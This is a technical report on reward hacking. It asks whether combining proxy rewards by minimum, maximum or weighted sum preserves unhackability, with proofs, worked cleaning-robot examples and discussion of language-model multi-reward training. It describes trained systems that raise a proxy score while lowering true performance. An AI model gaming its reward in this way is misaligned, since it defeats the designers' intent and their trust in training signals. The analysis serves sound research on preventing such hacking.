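# Whether minimum, maximum or weighted-sum combinations of proxy rewards preserve unhackability

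## What an unhackable proxy is and how proxies are combined

Reinforcement learning trains a system using a reward, a number that scores each of its actions. Designers can seldom write down a reward that covers everything they want, so they optimise a stand-in, the proxy reward, instead of the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy score rises while the true score falls. A proxy is unhackable if no change in behaviour raises the proxy score while lowering the true score. Designers often have several proxies, such as a correctness check, a brevity bonus and learned reward models, and merge them into one score by taking their minimum, maximum or weighted sum. The question is whether the merged score is unhackable whenever each proxy is.

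The minimum, the maximum and any weighted sum without negative weights preserve unhackability when they combine the proxies' expected total rewards for a whole way of behaving. When they combine the rewards for each single action, the weighted sum still preserves it, but the minimum or maximum can destroy it. These guarantees have limited use for a system that can vary its behaviour continuously, because very few proxies are unhackable in that case. Combining hackable proxies usually produces another hackable proxy, although a well-chosen weighted sum can sometimes be unhackable.

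### Policies, visit counts and return

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either with certainty (a deterministic policy) or according to probabilities (a stochastic policy). A reward function R assigns a number R(s,a) to taking action a in state s. The return of a policy π, written J(π), is the average discounted sum of the rewards it collects.

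A second way of writing the return makes most of the later arguments easy. Let F(s,a) be the policy's discounted visit count: how often, on average, it takes action a in state s, with a visit at time t counting as γ to the power t. Then

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F(s,a), summed over all states and actions.

A policy's return is an inner product of two lists of numbers, one that depends only on the reward and one that depends only on the policy. In a world with one state, two actions and γ = 0.9, the discounted visit counts of any policy add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. A policy that chooses the first action 70 per cent of the time has visit counts of 7 and 3. If the actions earn 1 and 2, its return is 7 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 13.

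A policy's return is linear in the reward, so adding two reward functions adds their returns. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies does not change.

### When a pair of rewards is hackable

The formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Fix an environment and a policy set, meaning the policies over which to judge. Two reward functions with returns J₁ and J₂ are hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

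J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable. When J₁ is the proxy and J₂ is the true reward, moving from π to π′ in such a pair increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward.

A proxy can be unhackable for two uninteresting reasons. It may be trivial on the policy set, meaning that every policy in the set has the same return under it, so changing policies can't raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Or it may be equivalent to the true reward, meaning that both rank the policies the same way, including ties, so they never disagree. A designer would like an unhackable proxy that is simpler than the true reward but neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

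The definition depends only on how the two rewards order the policies, not on how much they differ or how likely training is to move from π to π′. Skalse and colleagues chose this deliberately, because nobody can predict well which policies a training run will pass through or where it will stop. As a result, an unhackable pair guarantees that hacking will not occur, while a hackable pair means only that it could.

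The definition is also symmetric in the two rewards, because exchanging π and π′ swaps their roles. It allows ties, so switching policies in a way that raises either the proxy or the true return and leaves the other unchanged does not make the pair hackable.

### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms (attic, bedroom and kitchen), which gives eight deterministic policies. A reward is a list of three numbers, one for each room, and the return is the sum of the numbers for the rooms the robot cleans. The true reward is [1,1,1], so all rooms matter equally. One proxy, [1,1,0], leaves out the kitchen, and another, [1,0,0], leaves out both the bedroom and the kitchen.

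| Rooms cleaned | True [1,1,1] | Proxy [1,1,0] | Proxy [1,0,0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| all three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1,1,0] is unhackable. Any move that raises the proxy raises it by at least 1, and the most that such a move can lose outside the proxy is the kitchen, which is worth 1, so the true return at worst stays the same.

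The proxy [1,0,0] is hackable because going from "bedroom and kitchen" to "attic only" raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true return from 2 to 1. This is the only one of the table's 28 pairs of policies that the proxy and the true return rank in opposite orders, but a single such pair makes a proxy hackable.

A proxy can be hackable because it is too coarse, as well as because it omits something. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], a proxy that counts rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value rises from 2 to 3, the same proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (true value 2.5) above the kitchen alone (true value 3). There is no obvious way to tell the two cases apart without comparing sets of rooms.

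### Why agreement between proxies proves little

Unhackability is not transitive, so two rewards can be hackable with respect to each other even if each is unhackable with respect to a third. Skalse and colleagues show this with the trivial reward, which is unhackable with respect to every reward. If unhackability were transitive, no two rewards could be hackable.

The robot is a less degenerate example. The proxies [1,0,0] and [1,1,0] are unhackable with respect to each other because any policy that cleans the attic scores at least 1 under [1,1,0], and any policy that leaves the attic dirty scores at most 1. The pair [1,1,0] and [1,1,1] is also unhackable, as the table shows. But [1,0,0] and [1,1,1] are hackable with respect to each other.

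Several proxies can therefore agree with one another and all be hackable against the true reward, so checking only whether they agree would not reveal the problem. For example, [1,0,0] and [3,1,1] never contradict each other, because under [3,1,1] every policy that cleans the attic earns at least 3 and every other policy earns at most 2. But both rank cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, and the true reward [1,1,1] ranks these the other way.

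In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a related limit for panels of automated judges that score a language model's responses. If the real quality of each response were higher by some amount h, which may differ between responses, and every judge's error were lower by the same h, all the scores would be the same. An error that the judges share therefore cannot be detected from the scores alone. Detecting it requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions about the errors. Similarly, each proxy in a combination has to be compared with the true reward, or the best available evidence about it, because comparing the proxies only with each other can miss errors they share.

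### Three places to combine

A combination rule f takes one number from each proxy and returns a single number. This report considers the minimum, the maximum and the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ with nonnegative weights (a convex combination if the weights sum to one). In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) describe three points at which a designer can apply such a rule.

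- **At each step.** Combine the proxy rewards for each state and action into a new reward, f(R₁(s,a), …, Rₖ(s,a)), and take the return of that reward.
- **For each trajectory.** Let the policy run once, add up each proxy's discounted rewards over that run, apply f to the totals, and average the result over runs.
- **On the expected returns.** Work out J₁(π), …, Jₖ(π) first, each of them already an average over runs, and apply f once to the whole policy: f(J₁(π), …, Jₖ(π)).

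For a weighted sum the choice makes no difference. The return of the per-step combination is

Σ [w₁R₁(s,a) + … + wₖRₖ(s,a)] · F(s,a) = w₁J₁(π) + … + wₖJₖ(π),

which is the weighted sum of the returns. The trajectory level gives the same number, because, as the survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) puts it, the weights distribute over the expectation.

A minimum or maximum does not distribute in this way, as a small example shows. Suppose the robot works for two days, without discounting, and spends each day in either the attic or the bedroom. Under proxy A, a day in the attic earns 2 and a day in the bedroom earns 0. Under proxy B, these rewards are swapped. The robot's policy is to choose the room by tossing a fair coin each morning.

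Each day, one proxy reward is 2 and the other is 0. Over a whole run, the coin lands the same way twice half the time, giving totals of 4 and 0. Otherwise, both totals are 2. Each proxy's expected return is 2.

| Rule | At each step | For each trajectory | On expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Weighted sum, weights ½ and ½ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The order within the first two rows holds for every policy. In any single run, the sum of the daily minimums cannot exceed the smaller of the two proxies' totals. Averaged over runs, that smaller total cannot exceed either proxy's average. So the minimum never decreases from the step level to the trajectory level to the expected returns, and the maximum never increases.

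The level at which proxies are combined matters because it can change the ranking of policies, not just their scores. If the robot can also sweep both rooms lightly, earning 0.75 a day under each proxy, always sweeping scores 1.5 under every rule at every level. Sweeping ranks above the coin policy when the minimum is taken at each step (1.5 against 0) or for each trajectory (1.5 against 1), but below it when the minimum is taken over expected returns (1.5 against 2). If sweeping earns 1.25 a day instead, the ranking by the maximum also depends on the level. The coin policy ranks higher when the maximum is taken at each step or for each trajectory, and sweeping ranks higher when it is taken over expected returns. The weighted sum gives the same ranking at all three levels, with the coin policy higher in the first case and sweeping higher in the second.

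Mertens and colleagues found the same kind of divergence in trained policies. Their simulated firm assigns three workers of unequal skill to three tasks of unequal toxicity over 30 days, with each worker's exposure as a separate reward. Training at the trajectory level produced a rota that kept everyone's exposure near the monthly limit. Training on expected returns produced a policy that protected two workers and exposed the least experienced one. Training at the step level mostly kept workers on the task that suited their skill. These differences can't be attributed to the level alone, as they can in the two-day robot example, because each level used a different learning algorithm and the step level had a daily limit instead of a monthly one.

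### Which level people use

In language-model training, the system usually receives a prompt and gives one response, which then earns the reward. Each episode then has a single step, so the step level and the trajectory level coincide. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) applies the combination rule to the rewards of each response, averages the result over prompts and responses, and then uses the 2022 definition with the combined reward as the proxy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also takes the minimum over an ensemble of learned rewards separately for each prompt and response. So proposals to guard against hacking by training on the most pessimistic of several reward models normally use a per-step minimum, which can fail to preserve unhackability.

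The minimum of expected returns is used in research on multi-objective reinforcement learning to promote fairness between objectives. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents it as an alternative to the widely used weighted sum and gives resource allocation as an application. The minimum is harder to optimise than the weighted sum. *AETDICE* (2026) works through a two-step problem with another non-linear rule, a sum of logarithms. It finds that when this rule is applied to expected returns, the probabilities of all three actions must be solved for together, because the value of one action depends on what the policy does the rest of the time.

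For the same reason, the minimum of returns is generally not the return of any reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward can reproduce an ordering built from several returns only if some weighted sum of the rewards reproduces it. They conclude that no single reward can order policies as the minimum of returns does unless one proxy has the lowest return under every policy. Their statement also needs an exception for equivalent proxies, because the minimum of those proxies' returns orders policies just as each proxy does.

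The 2022 definition is about pairs of reward functions, so read literally it does not cover a minimum of returns, but it is easy to extend. Skalse and colleagues point out that their definitions depend only on the policy orderings, so orderings themselves can be hackable, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) states the condition for any two functions that assign values to policies. A combination is hackable if the policy set contains π and π′ with M(π) < M(π′) and J(π) > J(π′), where M is the combined score, whether rewards or returns are combined, and J is the true return.

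Whether a single proxy is hackable does not depend on its units or zero point, but whether a combination is hackable can. Both matter for a minimum or maximum, because they help determine which proxy counts. For example, adding 100 to every reward in proxy A leaves A exactly as hackable as before, but the minimum of A and B may then equal B everywhere. In a weighted sum, such a shift adds the same constant to every policy's value and so does not affect hackability, while changing a proxy's units amounts to changing its weight. Afrin and Shihab put their judges on a common scale before averaging by subtracting an offset from each judge's score and dividing by a spread, using separate data set aside for calibration.

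## Choosing the policy set

Whether a proxy is unhackable depends on which policies are considered. The cleaning robot's proxy [1,1,0], which leaves out the kitchen, is unhackable if the robot has only its eight deterministic policies. If the robot can also choose rooms at random, it can switch from cleaning only the kitchen to tossing a coin and cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails. This raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true return from 1 to 0.5, so the proxy is now hackable.

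Adding policies to a set can't make a hackable pair of rewards unhackable, because any two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders remain in the larger set. Skalse and colleagues prove that almost no pairs of rewards are unhackable on sets where policies can vary continuously, but that an unhackable pair nearly always exists on finite sets. Both results assume that there are finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions, that every state can be reached, and that each policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state.

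### Open policy sets

An open policy set contains some policy π₀ and every policy whose action probabilities differ from those of π₀ by less than some small amount. By Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper, if two nontrivial rewards are unhackable on such a set, they are equivalent on it. The proof below follows the paper's, with the crucial direction written out.

1. **From policies to visit counts.** Since every small change to π₀ is allowed, π₀ must take every action with positive probability, and so it visits every state. Dividing F(s,a) by the total for state s then recovers the policy, so different policies near π₀ have different visit counts. The visit counts of all policies lie in a flat space with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. That is also the number of action probabilities one can choose freely. A continuous one-to-one map between spaces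 of equal dimension turns open sets into open sets, so every small shift of π₀'s visit counts within the flat space gives the visit counts of another policy in the set.

2. **A direction that gains on one reward and loses on the other.** Returns are linear in visit counts, so the points with the same return as π₀ form a flat level surface for each reward. Let r₁ and r₂ be the directions in the flat space along which the two returns rise fastest, with lengths equal to the rates of increase. Neither is zero, because neither reward is trivial. Let θ be the angle between them, and shift the visit counts a little in the direction

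   v = r₁/|r₁| − r₂/|r₂|.

The first return changes at the rate r₁·v = |r₁|(1 − cos θ) and the second at the rate r₂·v = −|r₂|(1 − cos θ). Unless θ is zero, the first return rises and the second falls. By step 1, some policy in the set has the shifted visit counts, so the pair is hackable.

3. **From the neighbourhood to the whole set.** An unhackable pair must therefore have r₂ = c·r₁ for some positive number c. This relation holds throughout the flat space, including at policies far from π₀, so the two rewards rank every pair of policies alike.

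The robot example illustrates step 2. Suppose the robot chooses at random between doing nothing, cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and the proxy rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The angle between the two directions is 60 degrees. With the proxy as the first reward, the formula takes probability from the kitchen and splits it equally between the other two choices. Moving 0.02 raises the proxy return by 0.01 and lowers the true return by 0.01, as long as the kitchen's starting probability is at least 0.02.

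If policies may toss a coin at the start and remember the result, a shorter argument shows that any two non-trivial, unhackable rewards are equivalent. Some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. Mixing these two, with probability λ on the best, gives every return in between. So any policy π has the same return as the mixture with λ = α under one reward and the mixture with λ = β under the other. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would have a higher return than π under one reward and a lower one under the other, contradicting unhackability. Hence α = β for every policy, which makes the rewards equivalent.

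Skalse and colleagues point out that averaging action probabilities does not produce these mixtures. In a hallway, mixing "always left" with "always right" means picking one direction and keeping to it, while averaging their action probabilities means choosing again at every step. Policies without memory therefore need the longer proof.

### What an unhackable proxy's return looks like

Step 3 gives more than equivalence. Since r₂ = c·r₁, the difference between the second return and c times the first is the same for every policy. On an open policy set, a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable with respect to a non-trivial true reward therefore satisfies

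J_proxy(π) = c · J_true(π) + d, with c > 0,

where c and d do not depend on the policy. A trivial proxy fits the same formula with c = 0. If several proxies are each unhackable on such a set, all their returns are straight-line functions of the true return, and none of them slopes downwards.

The reward functions themselves can still look quite different. Another paper by Skalse and Abate, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identifies every change to a reward that keeps the ranking of all policies. There are three, and they can be combined:

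- Multiply the reward by a positive number.
- Redistribute reward among the possible next states, keeping its average for each state and action.
- Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. This is known as potential shaping.

Potential shaping does not change the ranking of policies because its contributions cancel over time. Suppose γ = 0.9, and Φ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. Entering the kitchen adds 9 to the reward, and leaving on the next step subtracts 10, which is 9 when discounted to the moment of entry. Only a term for the starting state remains, and it is the same for every policy.

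A designer can thus change the proxy's units and the timing of its rewards, but can't leave out anything that affects the true return.

### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

Skalse and colleagues show that the policy set is still open under two restrictions that exclude policies training is unlikely to produce, so the theorem still applies. The first restriction keeps only policies whose return is within ε of the best possible, for any ε above 0. The second keeps only policies that, in every state, give some action a probability of at least δ, for any δ below 1.

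For the near-optimal set, take an optimal policy and add a little random exploration in every state. Returns change continuously with the action probabilities, so with little enough exploration the policy and all its close neighbours stay within ε of the best. For the nearly deterministic set with δ = 0.95, take a policy that chooses its favourite action 97 per cent of the time and shares the other 3 per cent among the remaining actions. Small changes leave the favourite above 95 per cent. (The paper's proof misprints the condition on the amount of exploration, which has to be small.)

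The robot can hack the proxy [1,1,0] without leaving either set. Compare two policies:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| All three rooms with probability 0.95, otherwise nothing | 1.9 | 2.85 |
| Attic and bedroom, always | 2 | 2 |

Both policies are within 0.1 of the best proxy return, and both choose one action at least 95 per cent of the time. Moving from the first to the second raises the proxy return by 0.1 and lowers the true return by 0.85. The loss is much larger than the gain because the proxy does not count the kitchen, so a tiny improvement elsewhere raises the proxy return regardless of what happens there.

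Keeping policies close to a reference policy does not avoid the theorem either, since a small neighbourhood of a policy is itself an open set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reaches the same conclusions about open, near-optimal and nearly deterministic sets with a different proof, which compares how the two returns change with the action probabilities. That proof also covers returns that differ because they come from different models of the environment, not only from different rewards. Avoiding the theorem requires either a policy set with no open part or a weaker standard than unhackability.

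### Finite policy sets

A finite policy set has no neighbourhoods, so the small shift in step 2 may not lead to a policy in the set. The corrected Theorem 2 of the 2022 paper covers finite sets of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line. For any true reward, such a set allows a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

The proof turns the true reward R gradually into its opposite, −R, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. At the start every strict preference between two policies is as the true reward has it, and at the end every one is reversed. Returns change continuously along the path, so no preference can reverse without first becoming a tie. With finitely many policies there are finitely many preferences, and there is a first point at which one or more of them become ties. The reward at that point has reversed nothing, so it is unhackable.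 It has at least one new tie, so it is not equivalent to R, and the choice of path ensures that it is not trivial. (If R itself is trivial, any non-trivial proxy will do.)

This construction gives the robot's proxy [1,1,0] if it begins by lowering the kitchen's reward. The reward [1,1,k] equals the true reward [1,1,1] at k = 1. As k falls, cleaning more rooms still scores higher than cleaning fewer as long as k is above 0. At k = 0, six strict preferences become ties, including the preference for cleaning the kitchen over cleaning nothing. If k falls below 0, the proxy penalises cleaning the kitchen, and the two rewards are a hackable pair.

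Theorem 2 guarantees that a proxy exists, but not that it is simple or easy to find. How much the theorem helps with combinations is a separate question.

### Why the visit counts must not lie on one line

The original theorem asked only for two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the condition about the line, and a set of just two policies shows why it is needed. Suppose the true reward ranks π′ above π. A proxy can do one of three things:

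- rank π′ above π, which makes it equivalent to the true reward;
- rank π above π′, which makes the pair hackable;
- give both the same return, which makes it trivial.

There is no fourth possibility, so the proxy promised by the original wording does not exist.

The same happens with any number of policies whose visit counts lie on one line. Each reward's return changes at a constant rate along the line, so a reward can only rank the policies in order along it, rank them in reverse order, or tie them all.

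The original proof contains a mistake in counting dimensions. It needs a path from R to −R that avoids the trivial rewards. The path can go around them if they form a set at least two dimensions smaller than the space of all rewards, but a set only one dimension smaller can divide that space, as a wall divides a room. Skalse and colleagues reasoned that two policies with different visit counts were enough to make the set at least two dimensions smaller. But a reward is trivial on two policies whenever it gives both the same return, which is a single equation and removes only one dimension, so the trivial rewards block the path. A third policy whose visit counts are not on the line through the first two adds a second equation, and the path can then go around. The 2026 paper describes the correction as minor, and most finite policy sets of interest easily meet this condition.

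However, two-policy sets do occur in practice. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe a method that corrects a hand-written proxy using preferences between the behaviour of the optimised policy and a reference policy. Under assumptions that include noise-free preferences, they prove that if a round of repair leaves the optimised policy unchanged, that policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. They conclude that the repaired reward is unhackable on the set of those two policies.

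On such a small set, this means only that both rewards rank the optimised policy at least as high as the reference policy. It does not cover the policies that further training might reach. In their simulated insulin-dosing task, training on the repaired reward for longer than during the repair process eventually made performance worse.

### How linearity limits the choice

Even when a finite set allows an unhackable proxy, there may be few to choose from. Skalse and colleagues work through an environment with two states, 0 and 1, in which each action takes the system to the state of the same number. It starts in either state with equal probability, and γ = 0.5. There are four deterministic policies, with these visit counts:

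| Policy | Stay in 0 | Move 0 to 1 | Move 1 to 0 | Stay in 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Go to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Four policies can be put in 24 strict orders, but a reward function can represent only 12 of them. The table explains why. Adding the "go to 0" and "go to 1" rows gives the same result as adding 1.5 times the "stay" row to 0.5 times the "switch" row. Returns are linear in visit counts, so under every reward

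J(go to 0) + J(go to 1) = 1.5 · J(stay) + 0.5 · J(switch).

So no reward can rank both "go" policies above the other two, or both below them, which excludes eight orders. The unequal weights exclude four more. One of these, from worst to best, is "go to 0", "switch", "go to 1", "stay". If we shift the returns so that "switch" has return 0, "go to 1" has a positive return b. The left side is less than b, because "go to 0" has a negative return, while the right side is more than 1.5b, so the two sides cannot be equal.

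The same equation limits the available proxies. A proxy is a simplification if it turns some of the true reward's strict preferences into ties, reverses none and keeps all existing ties. Every simplification is unhackable, but an unhackable proxy need not be a simplification. For example, the robot's [1,1,0] is not a simplification of [1,1,1], because it breaks the tie between the attic and the kitchen.

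Suppose the true order, from worst to best, is "go to 0", "stay", "go to 1", "switch". There are six ways to merge neighbours into ties without tying all four policies, but linearity allows only two of them, tying the bottom two policies or tying the top two. For example, the rewards 0, 3, 2 and 1, in the order of the table's columns, give returns of 1, 1, 3 and 5, with a tie at the bottom. A tie between "stay" and "go to 1" is ruled out because it would put the return of "go to 0" exactly halfway between their shared return and that of "switch", so "go to 0" could not be the worst policy unless all four were tied.

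The rotation in the proof of Theorem 2 explains these numbers. The four sets of visit counts lie in a plane, so only the direction of the reward within that plane affects the order. As the direction turns through a full circle, each of the six pairs of policies ties twice, which gives 12 directions with a tie, separated by 12 stretches with a strict order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, the workshop version of the 2022 paper, gives the same total of 24 orderings, 12 of them with ties. The ties at the two ends of each stretch are the only non-trivial simplifications of its strict order.

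If the true reward already ties two of the four policies, it has no non-trivial simplification, because keeping that tie fixes the direction. Skalse and colleagues give a general test for finite policy sets. A non-trivial simplification exists if the number of dimensions spanned by the differences in visit counts between tied policies is at least two smaller than the number spanned by the whole set. For the test to work, the second number must also come from differences between policies. Skalse and colleagues instead count independent visit-count vectors, which can give one dimension too many. In the two-state example, the test would then wrongly indicate that a reward with a tie has a non-trivial simplification.

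### Infinite sets without an open part

Some policy sets are infinite but contain no open set, so neither theorem covers them. Skalse and colleagues give two examples built from three policies, A, B and C, which form a triangle in the space of visit counts. Suppose the true returns of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and their proxy returns are 1, 0 and 0.

Suppose the set consists of A and all mixtures of B and C. Both the true return and the proxy return are higher at A than on any mixture. The true return varies between 0 and 1 across the mixtures, while the proxy return is constant there. The proxy never reverses the true reward's ordering of two policies, so it is a non-trivial simplification.

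If the set is the whole outline of the triangle, it also includes the mixtures of A with B and of A with C. (The 2022 paper prints the same formula for both sets, but *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives the outline correctly.) Moving from B to a mixture of one quarter A and three quarters C then raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.25 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0.5.

No other proxy fixes this. The equal mixture of A and C has a true return of 1, the same as B. If a proxy ranked that mixture above B, a mixture with slightly more of C would still have a higher proxy return than B, but a lower true return. If it ranked the mixture below B, a mixture with slightly more of A would still have a lower proxy return than B, but a higher true return. An unhackable proxy must therefore tie B with the equal mixture, as the true reward does. This determines its direction in the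 plane of the triangle, so it is either equivalent to the true reward or trivial.

The first set allows a simplification because a gap separates A from the other policies. Skalse and colleagues do not have a general rule for which infinite sets without an open part allow a simplification, and they list this as a limitation.

Theorem 1 does not apply directly to a neural network with fewer adjustable parameters than there are free action probabilities. Such a network can't produce every small change to a policy, so its policies do not form an open set. Hackable pairs are still easy to find. If both returns can be increased at some parameter setting, but their directions of fastest increase differ, then some small change to the parameters raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

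## Combining the returns of unhackable proxies

Suppose several proxies are each unhackable against the same true reward on the same policy set. If a rule for combining their returns never falls when its inputs rise, the combined score is also unhackable. This holds on every policy set, finite or infinite, and covers the minimum, the maximum, the median and every weighted sum with nonnegative weights.

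### Why the result holds

J is the true return, J₁, …, Jₖ are the proxies' returns, and M(π) = f(J₁(π), …, Jₖ(π)) is the combined score. The rule f is non-decreasing if raising one or more of its inputs without lowering any others never lowers its output.

1. Take any two policies in the set with J(π) > J(π′).
2. No proxy ranks π strictly below π′, because that proxy would then be hackable. So Jᵢ(π) ≥ Jᵢ(π′) for every i.
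3. Every input to f is at least as high for π as for π′, so M(π) ≥ M(π′).

The combined score therefore never reverses a strict ranking by the true return. This follows from the definition alone, so it holds for any number of proxies, whether or not returns are linear.

The result requires every proxy to be unhackable against the same true reward. The cleaning robot's proxies [1,0,0], [0,1,0] and [0,0,1] each measure one room perfectly, but each is hackable against the true reward, the total [1,1,1], so the result does not apply to them. Adding them with equal weights gives the true reward, while weights of 3, 1 and 1 give [3,1,1], which is hackable.

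The result also helps to locate a fault, because if a non-decreasing combination of returns is hackable, at least one of the proxies was already hackable. Li and colleagues analyse a setup in which a language model can pursue either brevity or correctness, and training maximises a combination of the two rewards. In one of their settings, pursuing brevity earns an average of 1 for brevity and 0.1 for correctness, while pursuing correctness earns 0.1 and 0.91. The sum is therefore higher for pursuing brevity (1.1) than for pursuing correctness (1.01).

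Li and colleagues describe such hacking as a property of the combined reward, not of any single reward. But if correctness is the true reward, brevity is hackable on its own, because switching to it raises its score from 0.1 to 1 and lowers correctness from 0.91 to 0.1.

### Which rules qualify

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* builds the non-decreasing condition into its definition of a combination rule, and the common rules meet it:

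- **Weighted sum.** Raising the i-th return by x raises the sum by wᵢx, which is not negative if the weight is not.
- **Minimum and maximum.** Raising an input can't lower the lowest or the highest value.
- **Median.** When inputs rise, the number of them at or above any given level can't shrink, so the middle value can't fall. The same goes for any other quantile.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) lists, besides the weighted sum and the minimum, a lower quantile, a "soft" minimum and a rule that takes uncertainty into account. The lower quantile qualifies, but only some versions of the soft minimum do. The version −log(e⁻ˣ + e⁻ʸ) qualifies because it never falls when x or y rises. Another version, which averages the inputs with weights proportional to e⁻ˣ and e⁻ʸ, fails because raising the larger input can reduce its weight enough to lower the average. For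 example, it gives 0.27 for inputs of 0 and 1 but 0.14 for inputs of 0 and 3.

One way to allow for uncertainty is to subtract the variance between the proxies' returns from their average, which penalises disagreement. Suppose proxy A has a return of 0 under every policy and proxy B equals the true reward. Both are unhackable, but a policy with a true return of 1 scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and a policy with a true return of 3 scores 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75, so the combination is hackable.

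The same construction gives a counterexample for any rule f that is not non-decreasing. For such a rule, there are inputs x and y with xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every i but f(x) > f(y). Take a true return J that ranges from 0 to 1, and let the i-th proxy's return be xᵢ + (yᵢ − xᵢ)·J. No proxy's return falls as J rises, so each proxy is unhackable, even on all stochastic policies. The combined score is hackable because it falls from f(x) at J = 0 to f(y) at J = 1. Therefore, a rule preserves unhackability in every case exactly when it is non-decreasing.

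### An unhackable combination can be useless

Taking the minimum of proxy returns can preserve unhackability while losing all the information in the proxies. Suppose the robot can clean only the attic, only the kitchen or nothing, and the true reward is still [1,1,1]. On these three policies, the proxies [1,0,0] and [0,0,1] are both unhackable and nontrivial. But every policy scores 0 on at least one of them, so the minimum of their returns is always 0, which makes it unhackable but useless for training.

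A sum with positive weights never gives every policy the same return, provided that the true reward and at least one proxy are non-trivial. Suppose it did. When the true return rises, no proxy's return falls, so none could rise either, because the sum would then rise. Every proxy would therefore give equal returns to any two policies with different true returns. It would also give equal returns to two policies with the same true return, because both would tie with a third policy whose true return is different. All the proxies would then be trivial, contrary to the assumption.

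### The cone of unhackable rewards

The rewards that are unhackable against a given true reward form a convex cone: adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another. To see this, write unhackability as a product. The i-th proxy is unhackable exactly when

[J(π) − J(π′)] · [Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π′)] ≥ 0

for every two policies in the set. Multiplying this inequality by a weight wᵢ ≥ 0 and adding over the proxies gives the same inequality for the weighted sum. A weighted sum of returns is also the return of the weighted sum of rewards, so the new member of the cone is an ordinary reward function that standard training methods can use.

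This fact has already been published in terms of comonotonic functions. Under the condition given in *Measuring the lack of monotonicity in functions* (2014), two functions are comonotonic if moving from one point to another never strictly raises one function while strictly lowering the other. If the points are policies and the functions are returns, this is the definition of an unhackable pair. *A note on the induction of comonotonic additive risk measures* (Santos, Moresco and colleagues, 2023) uses the same product to prove that the random variables comonotonic with a fixed one form a convex cone. That paper is about finance, where two comonotonic investments never offset each other's losses.

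Santos and colleagues also prove that the cone is closed, so a sequence of its members can't converge to something outside it. The set of hackable rewards isn't closed. For the robot, [1,1,−0.1], [1,1,−0.01] and so on are all hackable against [1,1,1], but they converge to [1,1,0], which is unhackable.

### Adding and subtracting the robot's proxies

The proxy P = [1,1,0] leaves out the kitchen and Q = [0,1,1] leaves out the attic. Each is unhackable against [1,1,1] on the eight deterministic policies. The table shows the results of combining their returns.

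| Rooms cleaned | True | P | Q | P + Q | Minimum | Maximum | P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| kitchen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
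| all three | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The sum is the reward [1,2,1]. It counts the bedroom twice, but it is unhackable because no set of rooms scores higher than a larger set. The closest case is the bedroom alone, which scores 2, the same as the attic and kitchen together. The minimum and maximum are also unhackable. These results hold even though P and Q are hackable against each other, since moving from the kitchen to the attic raises P and lowers Q.

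The difference P − Q is the reward [1,0,−1], which is hackable. Moving from cleaning all three rooms to cleaning only the attic raises the return of P − Q from 0 to 1 but lowers the true return from 3 to 1. The reverse move raises P's return by 1 and Q's by 2, so P − Q falls even though both proxies rise.

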